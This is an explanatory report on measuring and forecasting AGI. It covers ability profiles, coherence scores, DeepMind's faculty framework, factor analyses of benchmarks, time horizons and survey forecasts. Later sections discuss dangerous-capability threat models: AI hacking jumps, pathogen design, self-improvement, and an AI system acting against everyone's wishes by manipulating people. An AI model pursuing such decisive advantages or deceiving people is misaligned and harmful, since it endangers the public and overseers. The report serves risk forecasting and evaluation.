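In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4 to score above 57 when it runs inside software that lets it act as an agent, with the largest gain in memory. That is a reasonable guess, but no one has published the assessment needed to confirm it.

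GPT-6 Astra has no published profile either. A week after its release, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the model's results with a long list of proposed tests of general intelligence. The society found strong evidence on several dimensions but no direct evaluation of others, and noted that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI.

Even a fresh assessment would miss some of the progress since 2025, because no domain can score above 10. According to figures AGI Society collected, Astra solves 97.6 percent of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Its mathematics score would still be 10, the same as GPT-5's. The cap makes sense in a test of whether a system has reached the level of a well-educated adult, but it removes information about how far a system exceeds that level in a domain.

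### How a total brings back the ladder

People treat a total score as a measure of how close AI is to AGI. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) presented the new scores under the claim that AI was already halfway to AGI. Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, has also given dates by which he expects a score of at least 95. A system could reach 95 with half marks for long-term memory storage and full marks for everything else.

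Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total. They give the example of a system that scores 90 but has no long-term memory storage, a form of amnesia that would severely limit what it could do. They recommend publishing the whole profile.

The arithmetic mean can hide an uneven profile because it lets a strength in one domain make up for a weakness in another. Suppose one system scores 50 percent in all ten domains, while another scores 100 percent in five and 0 in the other five. Both have an arithmetic mean of 50 percent. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, is 50 percent for the even system and 0 for the uneven one, since a single zero makes the product zero.

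These two averages belong to a family called power means:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^{\,p} + s_2^{\,p} + \dots + s_n^{\,p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

- *s* with a number below it is the score in one domain, from 0 to 100.
- *n* is the number of domains.
- *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and as *p* approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean. At −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, only the lowest score counts.

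In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati (2025) proposes calculating the mean for every value of *p* from −1 to 1 and averaging the results. This average is a coherence score, which is high only if a system is good at everything. Fourati applied it to an earlier version of the published scores, in which GPT-5's total was 58 instead of 57. The table adds the two invented systems for comparison.

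| Profile | Arithmetic mean | *p* = 0.5 | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten scores of 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Five 100s and five 0s | 50 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

A simple average puts GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI, but Fourati's measure puts it at 24%. Fourati concludes that simple averages have exaggerated progress, and considers even 24% optimistic.

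### What the coherence score depends on

GPT-5 scores zero for long-term memory storage, which would make its geometric mean zero. Fourati gets 16 because he replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, and his result matches a replacement of one millionth of full marks. With the current scores, that replacement gives a geometric mean of 15, while a replacement of one hundredth gives 39 and raises the coherence score to about 36. Hendrycks and colleagues report whole points, so their results can't show which replacement is closer to the truth.

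Fourati also simulates a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 percent on memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. The arithmetic mean rises by 3 points, but the coherence score more than doubles, to around 55. He sees this as a sign of how much one bottleneck holds a system back. The increase partly reflects a real gain, since a little memory is much more useful than none. But the formula determines its size, and no experiment has shown that the successor would be twice as capable.

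How the abilities are grouped affects the result just as much. McGrew's list has a single entry for long-term storage and retrieval, which Hendrycks and colleagues divide into two domains. If they had kept it as one, GPT-5 would score 20 percent on it, the average of its scores of 0 and 40 on the two domains. Its arithmetic mean over the nine remaining domains would be 61, and its geometric mean would be 54 instead of 0. The division is defensible, because a model can recall facts from its training and still be unable to store anything new. But the geometric mean depends on the list at least as much as on the model, since merging two domains changes it this much.

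Each domain score is also a total, so the same problem arises within domains. GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for reasoning combines full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other minds with half marks for induction and none for adapting to unstated rules. Fourati shows that a weighted geometric mean would reduce that 70 percent to 19 percent, and an unweighted one would reduce it to 5 percent. Any profile has to stop dividing abilities at some level, and strengths can still hide weaknesses below that level.

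Fourati cites ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's puzzle test, as outside support for his measure. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 percent on it, close to the model's coherence score of 24. This is weak evidence, because the match depends on which test he chooses. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 was scoring above 90 percent on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, so almost any coherence score would be close to one of these results or between them.

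The best average depends on the purpose. For someone deciding whether a system could replace an office worker, Fourati's measure is probably better than the arithmetic mean, since an employee who forgets everything overnight is little use even if they are good at algebra. But it can mislead someone assessing danger, because a system with superhuman hacking ability and zeros elsewhere would have a very low coherence score. Raising *p* towards infinity instead makes the power mean approach the system's highest score, which is more relevant when a single ability is enough to cause harm.

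### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind avoid the total altogether. Their framework of March 2026 divides cognition into ten faculties, drawing on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as on test scores. Eight are building blocks:

- perception, which extracts and processes information from the senses
- generation, which produces speech, text, movements and computer actions
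- attention, which focuses on what matters
- learning, which acquires new knowledge and skills
- memory, which stores and retrieves information over time
- reasoning, which draws valid conclusions
- metacognition, which monitors and controls the system's own thinking
- executive functions, which include planning, holding back a response and switching between ways of thinking

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Learning is a separate faculty, so the profile includes part of what Chollet wanted to measure. Storage and retrieval are a single faculty, whereas Hendrycks's list separates them.

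The protocol has three stages. First, testers give the system many tasks for each faculty, using private questions that can't have been in its training data. An independent third party audits the tasks and the results. The tasks should vary in format, so that a quirk of one format doesn't distort the result, and should include some that are easy for people and hard for AI. Second, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and access to tools. Third, the testers calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms on each faculty. They should also report how uncertain each figure is, since a model can give very different answers when it repeats a task.

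Burnell and colleagues illustrate the results with three imaginary systems. The first scores below the human median on at least one of the ten faculties and would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. The second scores above the median on all ten. The third scores at or above the 99th percentile on all ten, but they would still examine it further before drawing conclusions, because no sample of people includes the full range of human ability.

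They say that a system above all ten medians can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but the people it outperforms may differ from one faculty to the next. If the ten abilities were unrelated among people, only one person in 1,024 would be below the median on all of them, so a system just above every median would outperform only that share of people on every faculty. If people ranked in the same order on every faculty, it would outperform half the sample. Human abilities tend to be partly correlated, so the true share lies somewhere between. Because the correlation is only partial, far fewer than half of people would pass a test that required them to beat the median on every faculty.

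### A percentile with a new meaning

DeepMind's 2023 levels compared AI systems with adults who have the skill in question, while the new framework compares them with a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (roughly a high-school diploma). "50th percentile" therefore means something different in the two schemes.

The gap can be very large for a skill that few people learn. Suppose 2 percent of the representative sample can program, and a system outperforms everyone who can't, plus a quarter of those who can. The system is at the 98.5th percentile of the sample but at the 25th percentile of skilled adults, which is below Competent on the 2023 scale. The gap should be smaller for attention or memory, which everyone uses daily.

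Todd considers comparisons with randomly selected people uninteresting, because employers hire specialists for most jobs. DeepMind's researchers, however, want to know whether AI has the basic abilities that people have. Their choice of sample suits that purpose, but it doesn't suit an assessment of hacking skill. They also say nobody should deploy a system for a particular job without testing it on that job as well.

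Real profiles will require better tests. Burnell and colleagues see large gaps in the existing benchmarks for five of their ten faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In March 2026, they launched a contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these faculties. Entries closed in April, and Google scheduled the results for June 1.

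The two teams also disagree about what to test. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for some common aids that hide a weakness, such as very long inputs that make up for poor memory and search tools that make up for unreliable recall. They argue that long inputs are costly and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator.

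A model that saves notes to a file might therefore score better on memory in DeepMind's profile than in Hendrycks's. DeepMind's approach seems right for judging danger, since an attacker will use whatever tools are available. The effect of tools can be large. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent when different software managed its memory. Separate scores with and without the tools would show how much the tools contribute.

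### Measuring jaggedness

A jagged system is far better at some tasks than at others that people find equally hard. A profile can measure this jaggedness only if its scores are comparable across domains. GPT-5's full marks for mathematics and zero for memory storage are comparable in one sense, because full marks in each domain represent the level of a highly proficient, well-educated adult. But a system that scores 40 percent in both vision and working memory may not be equally far from that level in each, since the scores depend on how many easy items each test contains.

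Hendrycks and colleagues also publish no scores for a sample of people, so nobody knows how uneven an ordinary person's scores would be on their test. Few people would get 100 percent. Someone with a degree in history might do badly in calculus and musical judgement and still count as generally intelligent. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts for lacking robust human comparisons, and their percentiles would put all ten faculties on a common scale. But percentiles don't show how far ahead of people a system is.

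The models of 2026 still have uneven abilities, though the gaps can close quickly. GPT-5.6's low score on ARC-AGI-3 looked like a serious weakness in July, but Astra did far better two months later. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, doubts that the gaps have gone. He told Information Age, for *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, that he would "eat [his] hat" if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but finding such a thing would show only that Astra's abilities are still uneven and would reveal little about what it can do at its best.

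### Whether people are general

Both profiles treat the human mind as the model of generality, which some researchers think is a mistake. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people are not general intelligences, and that human-level AI and AGI are therefore different goals. Machines can do things that no unaided person can, so a general system would need to do more than match people.

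Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, made a related argument in a public dispute with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun holds that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general because people don't notice problems they can't imagine. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. No finite mind can be good at everything, but Hassabis argues that the human brain is general because it can in principle learn an enormous variety of things.

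They disagree partly about what "general" means. People are narrow when measured against every task a computer could pose, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, but far broader than chess programs and protein predictors. Chollet's view that human tasks are the only practical choice for a test is a convincing reason to test human abilities. It doesn't show that a system needs all of them to be very capable, or that a system with all of them has no other important abilities. Burnell and colleagues concede both points, since they think it likely that some parts of human cognition will turn out not to matter for AI and that AI systems will have cognitive processes that people lack.

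Psychologists found these abilities through factor analysis, which detects an ability only if people differ in it. If everyone can do something equally well, such as recognising that a cup still exists when it is behind a book, test scores don't vary and no factor appears. A list of abilities taken from intelligence tests could therefore leave out things that every person can do but a machine can't. Hendrycks and colleagues partly guard against this by adding tests of common sense and of judging whether a video is physically plausible. DeepMind's use of evidence from experiments and brain studies also helps, because those methods can reveal abilities that people share.

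### Who chooses the abilities

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that definitions of AGI contain value judgements about which abilities matter, and that researchers should not present those choices as purely technical. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney made the same complaint about OpenAI's charter, telling Information Age that deciding what counts as "economically valuable work" is a value judgement. Ideas of intelligence also vary across place and time, which IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives as one reason testing is so hard.

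The ability profiles avoid putting a price on work, but they still involve choices. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are in English and not culturally neutral, and that other weights would be reasonable. GPT-5's score depends heavily on the weights. It would score 97 percent if only knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing counted, and 28 percent if only speed and the three memory domains counted.

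*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also takes its domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. It gives each a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and averages the scores into a measure of generality, but assesses memory and processing speed separately. GPT-5's zero for memory storage, which sharply lowers its geometric mean in Fourati's analysis, would therefore not affect its generality score under this scheme.

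The choices are still not arbitrary, because researchers can defend their lists with evidence, and a test of general intelligence that ignored reasoning would be bad in any culture. Aguilera Briones makes the modest request that people who define AGI disclose their choices. He also wants public institutions to be able to contest and revise definitions from elsewhere. He finds that the models of 2025 clearly fail the strict reading of Hendrycks's definition, which requires a system to match people across the whole profile, and no reasonable choice of weights would change that.

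Publishing the profile is the best practical reply to the objection about values. A reader who thinks hearing is irrelevant can ignore that score, and one who cares mainly about memory can look at that score first. If a test reports only a total, readers have to accept someone else's weights. AGI Society describes an alternative that limits the influence of weights. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage list ten very different tasks and would count success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Excelling at one task can't make up for failing three others, but the choice of tasks is still a judgement.

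### Dangers that a profile can miss

Neither profile has an entry for hacking or for designing a pathogen. Hendrycks and colleagues chose to measure the abilities of an educated adult rather than specialist skills, so a model could gain a professional virologist's skills without scoring higher. They list these dangers separately, as types of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. "Pandemic AI" could engineer and produce a new pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI" could design and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure such as energy grids. "Recursive AI" could do all the research needed to build markedly better AI without human input.

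The basic abilities still matter, because a specialist skill often depends on them. A system with no long-term memory may lose track of an attack that lasts for weeks, however well it writes malicious code. But an attacker could keep the records and feed them back to the system, so a score of zero for memory doesn't show that the system is safe. To judge the danger, testers would need to measure the attack skill directly, compare the system with real attackers, and repeat the test with a person making up for the system's weakest abilities.

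## Whether AI abilities rise together

Separate scores tell forecasters more than a single total only if the abilities they measure can change independently. If every improvement to a language model raised its mathematics, memory and hacking skill together, one number would predict all three, and forecasters could go back to a single scale of levels. Researchers have tested this by comparing the benchmark results of dozens or hundreds of models. They find that a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others, but the strength of this correlation depends heavily on which models and tests they include.

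### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis starts from a table of test-takers and tests. Suppose four invented models take a mathematics test and a hacking test, each marked out of 100:

| Model | Mathematics | Hacking | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| B | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| C | 55 | 65 | 60 |
| D | 85 | 75 | 80 |

The mean mark on each test is 50. Guessing 50 for every mark gives an average squared error of 525, which is the variance of the marks. Guessing each model's own average instead is wrong by 5 marks every time, a squared error of 25. The models' averages therefore account for 500/525 of the variance, or about 95 percent.

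The average serves as the general factor here. With real data, a computer works out how much weight each test should get, then looks for further patterns in what is left. Many studies use a close relative of factor analysis, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variance. If there are *k* tests with equal variance, and the correlations between them average *r*, the largest component accounts for a share of at least

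$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. In the table, *k* is 2 and the correlation is 0.905, so the share is 1.905/2, which is the same 95 percent.

### One factor or three

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) carried out what they believed was the first such study of language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They found three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) but worse language modelling (−0.50). This is evidence that a change to a model can raise one ability and lower another.

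The three factors still overlapped, with comprehension correlating at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, so by the formula a single component would have accounted for at least 58 percent of the variance. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, which the researchers expected with only 29 language models, but a second method produced nearly the same groups of tasks.

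Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) and found one strong general factor, which accounted for 66 percent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 percent in typical studies of people. They did not call it artificial general intelligence, because their tests covered a narrower range than a full human intelligence test. That narrower range may also have inflated the figure. They also expected true AGI to be evident in spatial tests as well as verbal ones.

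Later studies all find a large common factor, but they differ on its size. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* each found a single dominant factor in a small set of popular benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, analysed a wider set after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 and gives the lowest figure, about half.

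| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2023 | 591 | 12 | 66% by one factor |
| Epoch AI, after November 2025 | those with at least 8 scores | drawn from 39 | about 50% by one component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation*, 2026 | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, 2026 | 19 | 5 | 90% by one component |

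Among the single-factor results, the share falls as the number of tests rises, but the number itself has little effect. With an average correlation of 0.73, the formula gives 78 percent for 5 tests and 74 percent for 39. The variety of the tests, the choice of models and the treatment of missing scores probably account for more of the difference. Epoch estimated missing scores from the results of similar models.

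Epoch AI's results vary with the data selected. For pairs of benchmarks with at least five tested models in common, it reports a median rank correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 for those of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding. With correlations of that size, one component would explain roughly three-quarters of the variance instead of half.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

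These correlations are the reason Epoch publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines 41 benchmarks, because no one benchmark is both easy enough for the models of 2023 and hard enough for those of 2026. The documentation for Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the equation at its core:

$$\text{predicted score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,(C - D)}}$$

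- *C* is the model's capability.
- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model should score 50 percent.
- α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise around that point.

For example, if a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 140 should score 12 percent, one at 150 should score 50 percent and one at 160 should score 88 percent. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known results. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

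The index is a modern ladder, but Epoch AI built it from evidence that the benchmarks mostly agree. It measures difficulty by how well AI models do, so it has no built-in human level. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. Deep Blue had the same problem on Legg and Hutter's scale.

Removing the main component leaves only one pattern that stands out from chance, and it is borderline. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named the pattern "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models. Epoch AI's later analysis, *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), found that Claude's advantage in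 software had lasted through most generations. Its gap in mathematics had nearly closed, and the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores.

Epoch offers two explanations for the main component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and they rise together only because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for the work on each. Benchmark scores would look similar in both worlds. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since it suggests that Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, but it isn't decisive, because training on one kind of task may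 also help with others.

Why AI abilities rise together affects how dangerous skills would develop. If the abilities are inherently linked, a developer could not make a model much better at programming without also making it better at hacking and chemistry. If the link depends on what developers choose to train, a dangerous skill could lag for years and then improve quickly once someone decided to train for it.

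### Why uneven models can produce a large factor

A general factor describes how models differ from one another, so it doesn't show whether any one model's abilities are even. If every model in the invented table scored 10 marks lower on hacking, the correlation would be the same and the factor would still account for 95 percent of the variance. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* gives a real example. In 2024, the leading models got about half the questions right on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. All of them shared this weakness, so it would hardly have affected the correlations between their scores. Hernández-Orallo's measure of generality avoids this problem because it applies to a single agent.

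Differences in scale can produce a general factor too. If someone tested children from age 4 to 16, vocabulary would correlate with running speed, because older children do better at both. Language models similarly differ in size and training. In the 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, model size correlated with all three factors, at 0.70 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for language modelling. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that size explained 25 percent of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor.

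A wide range of release dates also raises correlations. Scores on one of the tests in Epoch AI's correlation analysis run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any benchmark would rank those two models in the same order, and Epoch AI notes that such pairs push correlations up. When a test covers only models from a short period, its ranking is more likely to differ from those of other tests. Developers and regulators usually have to judge the newest models, which were released close together, so correlations across all models probably overstate how well one score predicts another for them.

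The general factor in AI abilities is real even if it comes from scale. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) used about 100 public models to show that a few underlying capabilities could predict performance on many tasks. Families of models differed mainly in how efficiently they turned computing power into those capabilities. Simpler tests also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. If developers keep adding computing power, that alone should keep many abilities rising together. This is less certain if developers put more of their effort into training for particular skills.

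The choice of benchmarks is harder to correct for, because nobody has a list of everything that models do badly. The 2026 study of 156 models concluded that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing, which would make a general factor look larger than it is across all mental work. Small changes to a test can also expose weaknesses that the original misses. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a school mathematics problem about picking kiwis, to which researchers added the irrelevant detail that five of them were smaller than average. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems altered in this way. Newer models may do better, but nobody could tell that the original scores were too generous until someone thought of the change.

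### Different speeds in different fields

Measuring abilities in hours of human work avoids some of these problems, because an hour means the same thing in every field. The research non-profit METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human professional would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks.

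The best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, contest mathematics and science questions, which were doubling every two to six months. On tasks that require operating a computer through its screen or web pages, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, growing at a similar rate but about two years behind. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software was growing much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

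Correlations would not show the gap in computer use or the slow pace of self-driving. A skill that doubles every 3 months, as contest mathematics was doing, grows 256-fold in two years, while one that doubles every 20 months grows 2.3-fold. On the logarithmic scale that METR uses, both are rising straight lines, so they correlate perfectly even though the ratio between them grows about 100-fold.

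METR cautions that its estimates for single benchmarks are noisy, and that it had to guess many of the human times. It also expects benchmarks to be easier for AI than real work, since people tend to build tests that are cheap to run and score. Benchmarks hardly cover management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR therefore expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

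Hacking is the clearest recent case of one AI skill improving faster than the rest. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit on how much text it could process.

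The overall index showed no comparable break. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Starting from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025, that rate would give about 160 in late April 2026. GPT-5.5 came out that month and scored 158.7, while its more expensive Pro version scored 161.7. The index contains almost no cyber benchmarks, so a jump in hacking ability alone could not have moved it much.

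Epoch also built a separate index from about fifteen cyber benchmarks. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the earlier cyber trend (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). These benchmarks mostly test whether a model can exploit a known weakness in software, so a single cyber score can hide a difference between that skill and finding new weaknesses. The evidence for a jump in finding new weaknesses is less clear. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

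This is good evidence that hacking ability jumped suddenly, but not yet that it will keep improving faster than other abilities. Epoch scales its cyber index to rise at the same long-term pace as its general index, so comparing the two can reveal jumps but not whether one field is steadily faster. AISI says it doesn't know whether the two models mark a new trend, and it has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Before those models, AISI's estimate of the rate of progress in hacking was close to METR's for software, which AISI calculates as a doubling every 4.2 months. The comparison with the general index also depends mainly on GPT-5.5, because Epoch's list of general scores does not include Mythos Preview.

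### Whether the unevenness will last

Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in an October 2025 talk that AI may stay jagged even as it improves. One reason she gave is that developers can train a model much more effectively when a computer can check its answers. A proof or a program is easy to check, but nobody finds out for years whether a business strategy was right. Another is that a model needs the facts of the situation in a form it can read. A programmer can paste in the code, but Toner's colleague who manages grants has to know which official documents are out of date and whom to call for an exception.

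Toner expects two other differences between jobs to matter. Some jobs involve opponents who try to trick the system, which makes AI harder to rely on in a military operation than in a research team. Others are partly physical. An experienced scientist could advise a laboratory by video call, but the advice would draw on decades of handling equipment.

People who expect the unevenness to disappear often argue that AI will eventually automate AI research and then fix its own weaknesses. Others extrapolate from past progress. Toner cites a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner that labels GPT-2 a preschooler and GPT-4 a smart high-school student, then extends the trend to an automated AI researcher. She accepts that they may be right in the long run, but she objects that they ignore the order in which abilities arrive, which may determine who gains power and who has time to respond.

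The evidence since then partly supports each side. Astra's rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 show that a weakness can disappear within months, so relying on any particular weakness as a safeguard would be reckless. But the jump in hacking is what we would expect from Toner's argument about checking, since an exploit either gives control of the computer or doesn't. Her argument about opponents suggests a limit on that jump. AISI's simulated company networks have no active defenders, and AISI says its results don't show how the models would do against well-defended systems.

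One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* argues that even small weaknesses can stop very capable AI from automating a whole task, because a system is only as functional as its worst component. That is a good reason to expect slow automation in medicine, where a hospital needs every part to work. These weaknesses offer less protection against crime, because an attacker can do by hand whatever the AI does badly. Toner expects such partnerships between people and AI to remain useful for a long time.

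### A small remainder at the frontier

The studies suggest that a common factor accounts for between half and nine-tenths of the variance in benchmark scores. The lower part of that range is probably more accurate for AI abilities in general, because the highest figures come from a few similar tests and from models of very different sizes. The remaining variance includes both random error and real differences between abilities, and nobody has reliably separated the two. An ability can appear as a separate factor only if several tests measure it, so researchers could easily mistake skill at hacking or biology for noise in a general analysis that has few tests of either.

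A real difference can explain little of the variance across all the models and still be dangerous, because most of those models are old or weak, and danger depends on a few of the strongest. At 14 points a year, Mythos Preview's 7-month lead over the cyber trend equals about 8 points on Epoch's general scale, where scores run from 54 to 162. That would barely affect a factor analysis, but 7 months is a long time for anyone trying to repair software before attackers can use such a model.

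The same is true of the invented models. If a hacking score of 65 is enough to do serious damage, model C is already dangerous. Someone who tracks only the averages, and expects danger when the average reaches 65, would think C is safe and D is the first dangerous model, even though the average accounts for 95 percent of the variance.

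## How the definition of AGI changes forecasts

A forecaster who tracks each ability separately has to combine several arrival dates into one forecast of when AI becomes dangerous. That date can be earlier or later than the one an average score would give, depending on how closely the abilities' arrival dates are linked and how many of the abilities are needed to do serious harm.

### One dangerous ability or three

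Suppose that hacking, designing pathogens and manipulating people each have a 30 percent chance of reaching a dangerous level within five years. If the three are certain to arrive together, the chance of at least one and the chance of all three are both 30 percent. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7 percent, and the chance of all three is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent.

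| Arrival dates | Chance of danger if one ability is enough | Chance of danger if it takes all three |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 30% | 30% |
| Equally likely to be the same or independent | about 48% | about 16% |
| Independent | 65.7% | 2.7% |

The same example can be turned into dates. Let λ (lambda) be the rate at which each ability arrives, and suppose that it stays constant. A 30 percent chance over five years makes λ about 0.071 per year. The median date, by which the chance reaches 50 percent, is then ln 2/λ, or 9.7 years away, for any one ability. For three independent abilities, the median waits for the first and the last are

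$$t_{\text{first}} = \frac{\ln 2}{3\lambda} \approx 3.2 \text{ years}, \qquad t_{\text{last}} = \frac{-\ln\left(1 - 0.5^{1/3}\right)}{\lambda} \approx 22.1 \text{ years}$$

A forecaster who starts treating the three abilities separately could therefore move their predicted date of danger more than six years earlier or more than twelve years later, without changing their mind about any single ability.

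Which row of the table is right depends on whether learning when one ability reaches a dangerous level would change a forecaster's estimates for the others. A shortage of chips would probably delay all three, which links their dates, while a new collection of virology data might bring forward only one. Correlations between benchmark scores don't settle the question, because two abilities can improve together and still reach dangerous levels years apart.

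### How many abilities a disaster takes

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six tasks at which a large advantage could be strategically decisive: improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and producing wealth. He thought building a machine with any one of these advantages might be as hard as building a general intelligence, in which case the two would arrive close together. But he could also imagine a specialised engineering program that excelled only at technological research. That ability might be enough to give it a decisive advantage if it invented a sufficiently powerful technology.

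Bostrom also argued that a system that excelled at improving its own intelligence could then acquire the other five advantages. If so, a forecaster would only have to predict self-improvement, even if an attack required all six advantages.

Others think a disaster would require AI to have much more than one strong ability. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) quotes Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert who contributed to the International AI Safety Report, on a scenario in which automated research quickly leads to the destruction of humanity. He says AI would first need many more practical skills that work in the complex real world. He also says many people pushed back their forecasts during 2025 as they realised how uneven AI performance was.

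Bostrom and Murray may both be right, but about different threats. A criminal gang that already has people to plan an attack and launder the money may need AI only for the hacking. An AI system acting against everyone's wishes would have to do the planning, persuasion and logistics itself, or trick people into doing them. The first column of the table applies better to the gang, and the second to the AI system acting alone.

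### Every task or every occupation

The longest-running survey of AI researchers shows how much a forecast can depend on the definition. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it since 2016. The project asks some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about "full automation of labor", which exists when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

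*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the survey's 2023 edition, in which the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the next edition, published in September 2026 using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), both dates have moved earlier, to 2042 and 2098.

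| Year of the answers | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | about 2060 | 2164 | about 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

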